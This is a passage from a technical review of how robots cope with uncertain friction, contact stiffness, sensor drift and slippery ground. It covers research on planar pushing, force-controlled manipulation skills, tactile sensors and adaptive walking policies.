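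The table's friction coefficient does not appear in the formula. Doubling it everywhere doubles both the largest torque and the largest force, so c stays the same. A strong arm that moves its hand along a fixed path then pushes twice as hard, and in theory the box ends up in the same place. A heavier box also follows the same path if its weight is distributed in the same way. Uneven friction or an off-centre weight changes the path.

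Some controllers plan explicitly for slipping. *Reactive Planar Manipulation with Convex Hybrid MPC* (Hogan, Romo Grau and Rodriguez, 2017) describes one that uses separate constraints for sticking, sliding left and sliding right. In one experiment it planned eight stretches of motion ahead, which allows 3⁸, or 6,561, sequences of contact types. Comparing them all was too slow, so a neural network trained on solved examples chose the sequence. The planning model used a fixed friction coefficient of 0.3 at the fingertip, so a worn fingertip could slip where the plan requires it to stick.

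The robot can also push with a flat paddle instead of a fingertip. In *Stable Pushing*, Lynch and Mason show that with several contact points, some pushing directions keep the object fixed to the hand.

### Thousands of pushes at MIT

*More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed* (Yu, Bauza and colleagues, 2016) tested how well this theory describes real pushing. A robot arm used a steel rod to push 11 flat steel shapes across four surfaces: ABS and Delrin (both hard plastics), plywood, and rubbery polyurethane. The researchers varied the contact point, direction, speed and acceleration, and recorded about 6,000 pushes for each combination of shape and surface. A sensor measured the force on the rod, and cameras tracked the object to within half a millimetre.

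The friction of each surface was measured separately by trapping a steel square in a loose cage and sliding it back and forth. Friction varied from place to place even on surfaces that looked uniform, with a standard deviation of 0.016 on Delrin and 0.064 on polyurethane. The direction of sliding mattered most on polyurethane, where the highest friction was about one and a half times the lowest. Polyurethane's coefficient of friction also rose from about 0.3 in slow sliding to 1.0 at high speed, while speed made little difference on the other three surfaces.

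Sliding also polished the surfaces. Over 100 passes, friction fell by 22.2 per cent on new Delrin, 13.6 per cent on ABS, 11.3 per cent on plywood and 2.3 per cent on polyurethane. Friction on Delrin and ABS levelled off after a short break-in period, but on plywood it was still changing at the end.

Friction at the rod was also uncertain. A test on a slope gave a coefficient of about 0.25. Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, later calculated about 0.15 from the forces during one push. The corresponding friction cones extend 14.0 and 8.5 degrees from the normal, so a force at 10 degrees would make the rod slip at the lower coefficient but not at the higher one.

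Yu and colleagues then repeated one slow, off-centre 15 cm push 2,000 times on each surface. The centre of the steel square ended an average of 64 mm from its starting point on Delrin and 100 mm on plywood, whereas a simulator based on the standard theory predicted 106 mm. The rule that a uniform change in table friction leaves the path unchanged therefore holds only roughly on real surfaces. Final positions also varied between pushes on the same surface, with a standard deviation of 3.4 mm on Delrin and 11.7 mm on polyurethane. On ABS, they formed at least three clusters instead of a bell curve.

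### Random spread and drift

The clusters suggested that the scatter was not purely random. Ma and Rodriguez pointed out that the pushes were identical relative to the square but not to the table. After each push, the robot dragged the square back to the middle by an off-centre ring without restoring its original orientation, so the next push moved it across the table in a different direction and the friction could differ.

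They fitted a curve that predicts the square's rotation from its starting orientation. In the table below, the spread is the standard deviation of the rotation, and the last column is the typical error in the curve's predictions.

| Surface | Fall in friction over 100 passes (Yu and colleagues) | Spread in rotation over 2,000 pushes (Ma and Rodriguez) | Error after allowing for starting orientation (Ma and Rodriguez) |
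|---|---|---|---|
| Polyurethane | 2.3% | 4.5° | 1.1° |
| Plywood | 11.3% | 4.7° | 2.1° |
| ABS | 13.6% | 3.2° | 3.0° |
| Delrin | 22.2% | 1.3° | 1.3° |

Starting orientation accounts for about 94 per cent of the variance in rotation on polyurethane and 81 per cent on plywood, but only 13 per cent on ABS and almost none on Delrin. Ma and Rodriguez attribute much of the remaining scatter on ABS and Delrin to wear, which the robot's routine made worse. On ABS, pushing and dragging kept returning the square to nearly the same orientation for about 150 pushes, then to a second orientation for the rest of the pushes. Hundreds of pushes therefore wore down the same part of the surface.

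An experimenter can plot the prediction error against the push number to look for wear, and against the starting orientation to look for directional friction. The robot can treat any scatter with no pattern in either plot as random. This method works poorly if the orientation changes only once, as it did on ABS, because either wear or directional friction could then explain a difference between early and late pushes. Deliberately varying the starting orientation avoids this problem, and Ma and Rodriguez suggest adding controlled noise to the resets. Repeating one reference push every hundred pushes would also measure the drift directly.

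*A Fast Stochastic Contact Model for Planar Pushing and Grasping* (Zhou, Bagnell and Mason, 2017) treats the friction coefficient as a random quantity. This is sensible when a robot has no data about the surface, but on polyurethane it ignores information that would remove most of the error. On a surface that is wearing down, it also mixes old measurements with current ones.

### Estimating friction from recent pushes

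A robot can't see friction, so it has to infer it from how objects respond. In *Model-Based Adaptive Precision Control for Tabletop Planar Pushing Under Uncertain Dynamics*, Ahmadi and Akgun (2025) trained a neural network that takes the next push and a short history of earlier ones and predicts how a box will move. The training data came from 10,000 simulated episodes of 100 pushes each, with friction drawn between 0.5 and 0.7 and mass between 0.3 and 0.7 kg.

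For pushes of 2 to 8 mm, the average position error was 0.3 mm with the history and 0.6 mm without it. For pushes of 8 mm to 3 cm, the errors were 0.8 and 1.0 mm. An older network design that also used the history had an error of 6.2 mm on the longer pushes, worse than using no history. Ahmadi and Akgun suggest that the history overwhelmed the information about the current push. Their own network processes the two separately.

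Some of the improvement may come from inferring the boxes' length and width rather than friction, since these also varied and the network did not receive them as inputs. The prediction test used the same ranges as training and kept friction constant within each episode, so it does not show how the network would respond if the surface changed halfway across the table.

*Adaptive-MHE* (Keshavarz, Ramirez-Serrano and Khadiv, 2026) tested that kind of change with a four-legged robot pushing a box. The controller uses a physics simulation to choose the robot's movements. In the background, a second program repeatedly simulates the last stretch of recorded motion with many candidate values for the box's mass and friction, then gives the controller the values that best reproduce that motion.

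In simulation, the floor's friction coefficient rose from 0.4 to 0.8 partway to the goal. For a 4 kg box, this raises the force needed to keep it moving from about 16 N to 31 N. A controller with fixed estimates reached the goal in 2 of 15 runs and stopped an average of 58 cm away. A controller that updated its estimates succeeded in 13 of 15 runs, and one given the true values succeeded in all 15. On the real robot, the box moved from smooth concrete onto artificial turf. The fixed controller pushed too weakly and the box stalled, while the adaptive one reached the target.

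The legged robot failed because its controller chose its effort using a model that underestimated the resistance. In the steel-square experiments, by contrast, a stiff arm on a fixed path automatically pushed harder when friction rose. The controller may not need to identify why the resistance rose. At a steady speed, an 8 kg box with a friction coefficient of 0.4 needs the same force as a 4 kg box with a coefficient of 0.8. The cause matters when the box speeds up or slows down, because the heavier box has more inertia.

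### A hidden weight and a strip of cloth

*Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026) shows the effects of uneven friction and weight most clearly. A Franka arm used its closed gripper to push a box to a marked position. A run succeeded if at least half the box crossed the goal marker and the box stayed within about 25 degrees of its starting orientation.

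The arm chose its pushes with a latent world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. An encoder compresses the images from two cameras into lists of numbers, called latents, and the model predicts the next latents rather than every pixel. At each step, a planner samples many possible pushes, uses the model to predict the result of each, and favours those whose predicted latents are closest to the latents of the goal image.

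In one real-robot test, the researchers hid a weight in the box to shift its centre of mass to the right. In another, they laid cloth under half of the track so that friction differed between the two sides of the box. The pretrained model succeeded in 26 of 30 runs with the ordinary box and table, but in 0 of 30 with the weight and 1 of 30 with the cloth.

Uneven friction can turn the box past the orientation limit, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the cloth doubles friction under one half of a 12 cm square box. The centre of friction then moves 1 cm towards the cloth. If a single fingertip pushes straight ahead at the middle of the rear side without slipping, the box begins to turn towards the cloth at about 1 degree per centimetre and turns faster as its angle grows. It would pass 25 degrees after about 13 cm. The robot observes the box again after every push, but its model still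 predicts the next push's effect as if friction were even.

The pretrained model failed almost every time with both the visible cloth and the hidden weight. Visual evidence of a change helps little if a model has not learned how that change affects motion.

To adapt the model, Suliga and colleagues kept all its original weights fixed and added small trainable networks totalling 4.53 per cent of the predictor's size. Some adjust the calculation inside the predictor, and another adjusts its output. They all add zero at first, so the model starts out unchanged. The robot then attempts the task three times under the new conditions, which supplied only 24 frames of data. After each attempt, the added networks train on the difference between the latents the model predicted and those computed from the camera images, without a reward signal or any information about what has changed.

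| Method | Hidden weight | Cloth under half the track |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, unchanged | 0% | 3.3% |
| Retraining all the predictor's weights | 20% | 100% |
| LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights | 30% | 66.7% |
| Corrections inside the predictor and at its output | 90% | 100% |

Each experiment had 30 runs, so the last row corresponds to 27 and 30 successes. The difference between those two could easily be due to chance, but the improvement over the unchanged model is unlikely to be. Full retraining did just as well as the new method with the cloth, so the new method's advantage on the real robot was mainly in the hidden-weight test. The new method also did best in simulation when the centre of mass was shifted, although it succeeded in only 56.7 per cent of runs.

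Lower prediction error did not guarantee better control. In simulation, corrections trained on the ordinary box reduced prediction error almost as much as those trained on the shifted box. But when the robot used them to push the shifted box, it succeeded in 6 per cent of runs with the first set and 72 per cent with the second. An engineer who checked only the average prediction error could therefore approve a correction that hardly helps the robot.

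The corrections also lowered the success rate once the original conditions returned. In simulation, the model succeeded on the ordinary box 54.0 per cent of the time with the corrections for the shifted box still active, compared with 85.3 per cent without them. Switching the corrections off restores the original model exactly, because its weights never changed, but the robot has to detect when to do so.

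### Detecting a new surface

*An Adaptive Framework for Reliable Trajectory Following in Changing-Contact Robot Manipulation Tasks* (Sidhik, Sridharan and Ruiken, 2021) describes a robot arm that detects changes in surface by touch and keeps a separate force model for each surface. As the arm slides an object, its software divides the sliding force by the force pressing the object down, which gives a value proportional to the friction coefficient. When the measured force changes suddenly, the arm stiffens its control to stay on its path and collects a batch of readings. It then selects a stored model or starts a new one.

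In a test with three surfaces, the arm recognised the ones it had already crossed, even when sliding in a new direction, and returned to gentler control much sooner than on an unfamiliar surface. The control method assumes friction on each surface is the same in all directions. On polyurethane like that in the MIT tests, it might treat a change of direction as a change of surface.

The arm easily detected when the block it was sliding moved from low to high friction, but sometimes missed the reverse. Sidhik and colleagues attribute this to the block's length. Its front edge meets high resistance as soon as it reaches a rougher surface, but when the block moves onto a smoother one, its rear is still on the rough surface, so the resistance falls gradually. The stiff controller also suppresses the jump in speed that might otherwise reveal the drop in friction.

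The block's length cannot be the whole explanation. If a 10 cm block presses down evenly with 20 N and crosses from a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.2 to one with a coefficient of 0.6, the friction force rises from 4 to 12 N, or 0.8 N per centimetre. It falls at the same rate when the block crosses in the other direction.

Uneven pressure could explain the difference. Friction acts at the bottom of the block while the arm holds it higher up, which tends to tip the block forward and press its front edge down. When the block enters a rough surface, the front edge meets more friction, which presses it down harder and increases friction further. When the block enters a smooth surface, the tipping force weakens and some of the load moves back to the rear, which is still on the rough surface. The front edge could also catch on a small step between the surfaces. Sidhik and colleagues did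 not test these possibilities separately.

Their remedy was to compare the measured force with the prediction of a fixed model, because a model that keeps updating can adapt to a gradual change and keep its error below the alarm threshold. Suppose the force falls by 0.4 N per step, the updating model corrects half its error at each step, and the threshold is 1 N. The updating model's error levels off at 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 N and never triggers the alarm, while a fixed model's error passes 1 N on the third step.

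An arm that doesn't detect a drop in friction keeps compensating for the old resistance and can surge forward. The box-pushing tests by Keshavarz and colleagues covered only the change from low to high friction, so they don't show how quickly the estimator would respond when a robot pushes a box from turf onto smooth concrete.

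## Contact in wiping a table and inserting a peg

To wipe a table or insert a peg, a robot has to press on something whose position it knows only approximately. If its estimate is off by a few millimetres, it can press too hard or fail to make contact.

### Stiffness and contact modes

A hand in contact with a surface behaves much like a spring. If the controller aims for a point at depth d below the surface, the contact force is

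F = k·d if d > 0, and F = 0 otherwise.

The stiffness k is the force per metre of compression, counting the arm and the surface together. Suppose k is 10,000 N/m and the robot aims to just touch the table. If the table is 3 mm higher than the robot's model predicts, the hand presses with 30 N. If the table is 3 mm lower, the hand stops in the air and exerts no force on it. The average force across these two cases is 15 N, even though the average height error is zero.

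Contact forces also build up faster than most policies can react. When a hand moving at 100 mm/s meets this surface, the force at first rises by 1 N per millisecond. If the hand has an effective mass of 2 kg and we ignore damping and motor force, the force peaks at about 14 N after 22 ms and the hand bounces off after 44 ms. A policy that receives 20 camera images a second gets one every 50 ms, so the whole impact can happen between two images. Many policies use images even less often, because they issue an action chunk, a short sequence of commands, before taking in a new one.

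Contact also changes which equations of motion apply. A contact mode specifies which surfaces touch and whether each contact sticks or slides. Pushing down on a peg moves it with almost no resistance if it is over its hole, but produces force and no motion if it rests on the rim. Inside the hole, a tilted peg can wedge between opposite walls, and pushing harder jams it tighter. A sideways error of a millimetre can determine which of these happens.

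A softer arm makes height errors less harmful. The arm and the surface act like two springs in series, with a combined stiffness of k₁k₂/(k₁ + k₂). An arm of 1,000 N/m against a surface of 10,000 N/m gives about 909 N/m, so a 3 mm height error changes the force by only 2.7 N. If a wiping task needs between 5 and 15 N, the soft arm tolerates 11 mm of variation in height, compared with 1 mm at a combined stiffness of 10,000 N/m. However, the soft arm is less accurate along the surface. If friction pulls on the wiper with 10 N, the arm lags about 1 cm behind its target.

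### Neural networks and stiff contact

A learned dynamics model has to reproduce the sharp corner in the force law at d = 0, but neural networks tend to fit the smoothest curve through their data. Suppose the training data for the 10,000 N/m surface include 0 N at 2 mm above it, 20 N at 2 mm below it, and nothing in between. A straight line through those points predicts 5 N at 1 mm above the table, where there is no contact, and 15 N at 1 mm below it, where the true force is 10 N. A robot that plans with this model may stop in the air when the model predicts it is pressing on the table.

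Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, tested how contact stiffness affects a network's ability to predict motion. They simulated a 10 cm cube tumbling onto a floor and varied only the stiffness of the contact. The cube sank up to 12 mm into the hardest floor and up to 40 mm into the softest. They added small measurement errors to the recorded motion and trained networks to predict the cube's next velocity, tuning the training settings separately for each floor.

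The networks trained on 5,000 falls onto the hard floor predicted the cube's path over about a third of a second less accurately than those trained on 50 falls onto the softest floor. Going from 50 to 5,000 falls cut the gap between test and training error more than a hundredfold on the two softer floors, but less than tenfold on the hard one. With noisy measurements, any model predicts stiff contact less accurately than soft contact, but this accounted for only about half of the networks' training error.

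Even the hard floor was soft by everyday standards. Its stiffness was roughly 900 N/m for this 0.37 kg cube, comparable to the default in MuJoCo, the simulator used. A learning method that works with MuJoCo's default settings may therefore do worse on real rigid parts.

Other work suggests that the network's design was a large part of the problem. *ContactNets* (Pfrommer and colleagues, 2020) had already built the structure of contact into the model. Its networks learn the objects' shapes and friction, which vary smoothly, and a physics solver computes the sudden changes at contact. The method learned realistic impacts and sticking from 60 seconds of real data. In *Graph network simulators can learn discontinuous, rigid contact dynamics*, Allen, Guevara and colleagues (2023) found that a more general design also works. After training on only 8 to 16 tosses of a real cube, their graph networks,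 which pass information between connected points, predicted its motion more accurately than highly engineered robotics simulators. The researchers conclude that rigid contact is not a fundamental obstacle for a suitable network.

*RiCo* (Ouyang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural simulator in which each point on an object's surface receives information only from nearby points on other surfaces. The network predicts how a few points on the object will move, then finds the single rigid motion that fits them best. Over 100 frames, this reduced position errors by 31 to 35 per cent compared with earlier neural simulators. However, the average depth to which objects overlapped still differed from the reference simulation by 2.22 mm. On a surface with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, that difference corresponds to a force of 22 N, which is too large an error for setting a wiping force, though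 the model may still predict where a billiard ball rolls. The network also takes each object's mass, friction coefficient and bounciness as inputs, which a working robot usually doesn't know.

Another approach is to work out the contact state before predicting motion, as *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) does. The paper reports that one-step predictors without contact information drift as their errors build up.

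Stiff contact also complicates training a policy in simulation. Some simulators calculate a slope, which is how much the outcome changes when a command changes slightly, and the training procedure follows it. For a hand just above a table, the slope is zero because aiming slightly lower still produces no force. Smoothing the contact so that force begins before the surfaces touch makes the slope nonzero, but it also makes the physics less realistic. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) instead keeps the contact stiff and averages the slopes over several slightly perturbed copies of the simulation.

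### Pressing to a target force

A robot that measures force can press correctly without knowing exactly where the surface is. *ForceHarness* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds a set of contact skills on this principle, including pressing, sliding and searching for a hole. A general-purpose AI model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chooses a skill and a target force. The model takes seconds to make each decision, so separate software runs the skill and stops it when a contact event occurs.

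To press with a force F_d, the software shifts the hand's target position at each step by

Δp = c(F_d − F)Δt,

where F is the measured force, c a fixed gain and Δt the length of a step. Each shift changes the force by K·Δp, where K is the stiffness of the arm and surface together. The force error therefore goes from e to (1 − λ)e, with λ = K·c·Δt.

This rule does not use the table's height. It keeps moving the target until the force is right, as integral action does. Before contact, the simulated arm approaches at 20 mm/s, so a table 3 cm lower delays contact by only 1.5 seconds.

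Stiffness affects whether the error shrinks or grows. Sun and colleagues use a pressing gain of 0.0045 m/s per newton and steps of 0.05 s. With K = 1,000 N/m, λ is 0.225 and the error shrinks by about a fifth per step. With K = 10,000 N/m, λ would be 2.25, so each correction would overshoot by more than the error it was meant to correct, and the hand would repeatedly strike the table.

To find a hole, the software presses the peg down lightly and moves the peg's target position outwards in a spiral. A drop in the force indicates that the peg is over the hole, and the software then pushes the peg in.

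### Four tasks under shifted conditions

Sun and colleagues tested the skills in HiddenPhys, a set of seven simulated tasks that each hide one physical quantity. For four of the tasks, they also changed the range of that quantity:

- **Weight:** the robot sorts a cube by its mass. The two possible masses changed from 0.15 and 0.60 kg to 0.30 and 0.45 kg.
- **Centre of mass:** the robot sorts bars into balanced and off-centre ones. The offset shrank from 4 cm to 2.5 cm.
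- **Wiping:** the robot clears 12 spots, pressing on each with at least 5 N and less than 15 N. The table was originally up to about 6 cm below its nominal height, and the shift lowered it by up to another 3 cm.
- **Peg insertion:** the standard deviation of the error in the reported hole position grew from 15 mm to 25 mm along each axis.

The comparison included two kinds of policy trained on about 200 demonstrations per task. Diffusion Policy produces an action chunk by removing noise from random numbers in several steps. π0.5 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and a written instruction to robot commands. Nobody retrained either policy after the shift. Each controller attempted each task 20 times under the original conditions and 20 times under the shifted ones, so the success counts below are out of 80.

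| Controller | Original conditions | Shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, with force | 77 | 68 |
| Hand-written, position only | 25 | 22 |
| Diffusion Policy | 52 | 40 |
| Diffusion Policy with force input | 57 | 43 |
| π0.5 | 44 | 35 |
| π0.5 with force input | 42 | 35 |
| GPT-6 Astra without force | 44 | 37 |
| GPT-6 Astra with ForceHarness | 75 | 69 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 without force | 48 | 39 |
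| Claude Fable 5.2 with ForceHarness | 75 | 71 |

On wiping, π0.5 without force input fell from 14 successes out of 20 to 3. Its total across all four tasks fell by only 9, because it gained 2 successes on the other three combined. Without force input, the policy had to infer the table's height from camera images, and its demonstrations included few tables this low. The policies with force input did about as well on wiping as before, although π0.5 with force input had succeeded only 7 times out of 20 under the original conditions.

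A larger test of Diffusion Policy used 50 episodes per task, or 200 in total. After the shift, its successes fell from 128 to 107 without force input and from 151 to 117 with it. The advantage from force input therefore shrank from 23 successes to 10.

GPT-6 Astra with ForceHarness had only 6 fewer successes under the shifted conditions. Across matched pairs of episodes, 8 succeeded only under the original conditions and 2 only under the shifted ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Sun and colleagues gave the general-purpose models an advantage by putting the new ranges in their written instructions. That advantage cannot explain the whole result, since the same models without force also had the new ranges and lost 7 and 9 successes from a much lower starting point.

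In the weight task, a shift can cause errors even when the decision rule remains correct. The hand-written controller separates light from heavy cubes at 0.375 kg, which is midway between the two masses in both versions. But the distance from each mass to the threshold fell from 0.225 to 0.075 kg, or from about 2.2 to 0.7 N, so a force sensor error of a few tenths of a newton is a much larger fraction of that distance.

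### What force readings leave unsolved

Adding force to a policy's inputs does not ensure that the policy uses it well. Across all seven tasks under the original conditions, Diffusion Policy succeeded in 203 of 350 episodes without force input and 204 with it. Force input led to 23 more successes on the four tasks above but 22 fewer on the other three: stacking cubes, opening a latched door and testing whether a door is locked. It also raised the median peak force on peg insertion from 12.4 to 40.0 N. Sun and colleagues argue that reading force does not make a policy probe its surroundings or limit how hard it presses.

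Much of the improvement with ForceHarness came from the skills themselves. Five smaller OpenAI models succeeded in 18 per cent of episodes without force, 54 per cent with the force skills and only brief reports of contact events, and 70 per cent with the skills and full force measurements. The skills and brief reports thus produced about two-thirds of the gain.

A force reading also gives little information about where a hole is. While a peg rests on a flat plate, the reading is the same whether the hole is 1 cm or 3 cm away. The peg in HiddenPhys has about 4.5 mm of clearance, so with the original position errors, a robot that just pushed down at the reported position would hit the hole about 4 per cent of the time. After the shift, it would do so less than 2 per cent of the time.

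A spiral search solves this but takes time. The length of a spiral out to radius r is πr² divided by the spacing between turns. With a spacing of 4 mm, the average path to the hole grows from about 35 cm to 98 cm after the shift. Most of GPT-6 Astra's failures on the shifted peg task began with a first search that settled in the wrong place.

The force reading can also be wrong. Sun and colleagues also used a real Franka arm without a force sensor at the wrist and estimated force from the joint torques. With the arm at rest, the estimate had only 0.03 to 0.05 N of noise, but its zero point shifted by a few newtons with joint friction, the direction of approach and the angle of the wrist. Averaging more readings doesn't remove this shift, which is the same problem that a wrong friction model causes in a gearbox.

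They therefore reset the zero before each skill that started with an empty hand, and let the arm relax for 0.8 seconds after each movement before taking a reading. Relaxing reduced the typical difference between successive empty-hand readings from 1.07 to 0.08 N. With these precautions, GPT-6 Astra wiped a whiteboard in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 without force readings, and inserted a USB plug in 8 of 10, compared with 0.

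### Touch sensors that change

Many robots measure contact at the fingertip instead. In a common design, a small camera inside the finger films a soft gel from behind, and the imprint in the gel shows the shape and force of the contact. The images provide more detail than a single force reading, but they give a policy more inputs that can change.

Even an undamaged sensor can produce unfamiliar images, which is another case of covariate shift. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TacDyn-WAM* that demonstrations contain only imprints from contacts close to the correct one. If the hand is slightly off position or presses slightly harder, the imprint can change a lot while the ordinary camera view barely changes.

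Their remedy is a world action model (WAM), a policy that generates its commands together with a prediction of how the scene will evolve. It predicts a compressed description of how the contact is changing, such as whether the imprint is deepening, sliding or rotating, rather than every pixel of the next imprint. On five real-robot tasks, it succeeded in 71 per cent of attempts, 16 percentage points more than an earlier policy that also used touch. Pretraining on about 6,000 recordings with both vision and touch raised the success rate to 85 per cent.

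Replacing a touch sensor's gel changes the sensor. *DexSkin* (Wistreich, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy to turn a pen upright using touch and joint readings but no camera view of the scene. With DIGIT sensors, which use a gel and a camera, the policy succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts. After the researchers swapped the gels between the two fingers, it succeeded in none. A policy without touch sensing had succeeded in 19 of 20, so the altered touch data were worse than no touch data. Subtracting an image of each gel taken without contact restored the score to 20 after the swap, but with new gels the policy succeeded in only 15.

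Their own sensor, a soft skin that measures pressure electrically, performed better but also needed calibration. In a harder version of the task, someone turned the pen back and the robot had to detect and correct this. The policy succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts with the original skins and 5 of 20 with replacements. A three-minute calibration raised this to 14 of 20. The calibration presses an inflated membrane evenly against the whole skin and matches the new skin's readings to the old one's.

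*TactX* (2026) trains a shared representation for several types of sensor, so that a policy trained with one type can run with another. On four tasks that included wiping a board and inserting a plug, the average success rate after a change of sensor was 45.9 per cent, compared with 27.5 per cent for policies that used vision alone.

Replacement is often unavoidable because the soft surfaces of tactile sensors wear out. According to *PolyTouch* (2025), gels can peel away from their backing under large forces and tear under repeated rubbing. *A Durable Vision-Based Tactile Fingertip for Robotic Manipulation* (Cottrell, Tippur and Adelson, 2026) describes a test in which a probe pressed into several sensors with 39 N, 45 times a minute. The surface films of two commercial sensors, the GelSight Mini and DIGIT, ruptured after 25 to 35 minutes, or about 1,100 to 1,600 presses. The paper's own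 fingertip, protected by a polyurethane film, still worked after at least five days, or more than 300,000 presses. The test was deliberately harsh and doesn't predict how long a sensor will last in normal use.

Damage to the new fingertip developed gradually, which gives an operator time to plan a replacement. The sensing surface is a cartridge that snaps on without rewiring, but the experiment with swapped gels suggests that a policy may still need a new no-contact image after each replacement.

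A touch sensor's readings can drift well before its surface breaks. *TacCap* (2025) measured how much the range of readings from its fibre-optic fingertip sensor shrank with use, and also gave a figure for the DIGIT sensor. *OpenTac* (2026) tested an open design for touch-sensing skins, and *Tactus* (2026) tested gloves that record human demonstrations.

| Sensor | Use | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
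| DexSkin (Wistreich and colleagues) | 500 presses of up to 11 N over eight hours | 2.09% at peak load, 1.72% at zero load |
| TacCap (*TacCap*) | 1,760 contacts | 3.74% |
| DIGIT (*TacCap*) | 100 touches | 14% |
| OpenTac (*OpenTac*) | 10 hours of repeated pressing | Readings settled after the first two hours |
| Tactus (*Tactus*) | More than 15 hours across three gloves | The zero reading drifted on two gloves |

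The sensors cannot be ranked from these figures because the loads and measures differ. A 2 per cent drift is harmless when the robot only has to keep its pressing force between 5 and 15 N. It matters more when a policy has to compare two similar weights or detect a very light touch.

*Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics* (2026) warns that worn coatings, clouded gels and slow permanent deformation can invalidate a sensor's calibration without any visible fault. It calls for sensors that monitor themselves and recalibrate in place. A short check at the start of each session is simpler. In the Tactus tests, people pressed each fingertip against a reference sensor, and a single scaling factor from that check made the median force error 1.7 to 2.9 times smaller.

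The check needs at least two readings, one without contact and one under a known force. Suppose a sensor exaggerates force by 10 per cent and also adds a constant 0.5 N, so that a true force of 9 N appears as 10.4 N. The reading without contact reveals the 0.5 N offset, but subtracting it leaves an error of 0.9 N, which only the reading under a known force can reveal. Both readings would probably miss a small tear elsewhere on the gel. To find one, a technician can press the same small object into several parts of the surface and compare the imprints with those made when the gel was new.

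## A walking robot on slippery ground or with a damaged leg

A walking robot puts a foot down several times a second, and each step has to hold the body up and push it along. If a foot slips or sinks, or a motor in the leg fails, the robot has a fraction of a second to change its movements before it falls.

### What a step requires of the ground

Coulomb's law limits the horizontal force at a foot to the friction coefficient times the force pressing the foot down. On a laboratory floor with a coefficient of 0.8, friction can speed up or slow down the body of a four-legged robot like the Unitree A1 by at most 7.8 m/s². On an oily sheet with a coefficient of 0.1, the limit is 1 m/s². If a stumble sends the body sideways at 0.5 m/s, the robot can stop it within 1.6 cm on the floor but needs 13 cm on the sheet, and by then the body may no longer be above the feet.

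Friction also limits the length of a step. A leg that pushes along its own length, at an angle θ from vertical, needs a friction coefficient of at least tan θ. With the hip 30 cm above the ground, the foot can be up to 24 cm ahead of the hip on the floor but only 3 cm ahead on the sheet. The foot slips most easily at the start and end of each step, when it carries little weight.

Most robots detect a slip late. They estimate the foot's speed from joint readings and body motion, and this estimate is noisy even in normal walking, so the threshold for detecting a slip has to be high. In *SlipSense*, Liu, Cheah and Chuah (2026) instead built a 65 g rubber foot containing pressure sensors and a motion sensor. They trained a neural network to reproduce the foot's readings during stable walking, then treated readings it reproduced badly as slips.

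A four-legged robot with this foot trotted at up to 0.3 m/s from a floor with a friction coefficient of about 0.8 onto a lubricated vinyl sheet with a coefficient of about 0.1. The system detected slips after an average of 24 mm of sliding, with an accuracy of 85.9 per cent. Its detection resolution was 3.3 times finer than that of an older method based on estimated foot speed, which implies that the older method detected slips after about 80 mm.

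A foot sliding at 0.3 m/s moves 24 mm in 0.08 seconds and 80 mm in 0.27 seconds. If the body tips like an upside-down pendulum 30 cm tall and starts 2 cm off balance, it will be 2.2 cm off after 0.08 seconds and 4.9 cm off after 0.27 seconds. The new foot only detects slips, and Liu and colleagues leave connecting it to the robot's controller for later work.

### Why the policy keeps walking as if it had grip

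A walking policy typically outputs target angles for the joints, and a simple controller turns the difference between target and actual angles into torque. Suppose the policy moves a foot 5 cm backwards relative to the body. On ground with good grip, the foot stays still and the body moves 5 cm forwards. On oil, the foot might slide back 4 cm while the body moves forwards only 1 cm. The joint angles are the same in both cases, so a policy that relies mainly on current joint angles may send the same next command.

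The robot's estimate of its speed can be wrong for the same reason. If its software assumes that a foot on the ground does not move, it counts the slide as forward progress. Gu, Oke and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Waddle* that many walking models rely on this no-slip assumption.

Soft ground breaks a different assumption, that the ground will stop the foot at the expected height. If a robot's left and right feet are 30 cm apart and only the left ones sink, by 3 cm, its body tilts by about 6 degrees. The robot then has to lift those feet out of their holes before it can swing them forwards. *GM-Loco* (2026) describes a humanoid robot whose policy adjusts how high it lifts its feet and how often it steps. The robot cannot measure the ground's stiffness directly, so a neural network infers the terrain's properties. The policy was tested on real basalt, dry sand and beach sand.

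Extra grip can also slow a walking robot. Gu and colleagues tested a 2.3 kg two-legged robot with curved feet on slippery plastic (μ = 0.12) and on rubber (μ = 0.45). The version with a high centre of mass and a penguin-like waddle was the fastest of four on plastic, at 0.261 m/s. On rubber it reached only 0.043 m/s, while the versions with a low centre of mass reached about 0.107 m/s. The reported energy figures imply that the waddling version drew roughly the same power on both surfaces, 21 W on plastic and 24 W on rubber. The researchers suggest that the feet need to slide sideways a little to accommodate the fixed leg motion, and that rubber resists this.

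### Rapid Motor Adaptation

A robot can work out what kind of ground it is on by comparing its recent commands with the motion that followed. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) used this idea in Rapid Motor Adaptation, which became a standard method for legged robots. The method trains two neural networks in simulation and runs them on the real robot without further training.

The first network is the walking policy. The simulator varies 17 quantities, which describe the payload's mass and position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction coefficient and the local height of the ground. An encoder E compresses these quantities, e, into eight numbers, z, which the policy π receives along with the robot's state x and its previous command:

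z(t) = E(e(t))

u(t) = π(x(t), u(t−1), z(t)).

The encoder and the policy learn together by trial and error. The reward favours moving forwards at up to 0.35 m/s and penalises wasted effort, jerky movement and sliding feet. Training took about a day on one desktop computer and covered 1.2 billion time steps, equivalent to about 139 days of walking at 100 time steps a second.

A real robot does not know e, so a second network, the adaptation module φ, estimates z from the last 50 states and commands, which cover half a second:

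ẑ(t) = φ(x(t−50), u(t−50), …, x(t−1), u(t−1)).

The correct z is available in simulation, so the module can learn by reducing the difference between ẑ and z. During this training, the simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates, which are bad at first. Its training data therefore include many stumbles that would not occur if the policy always received the correct z. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second and the policy issues commands 100 times a second.

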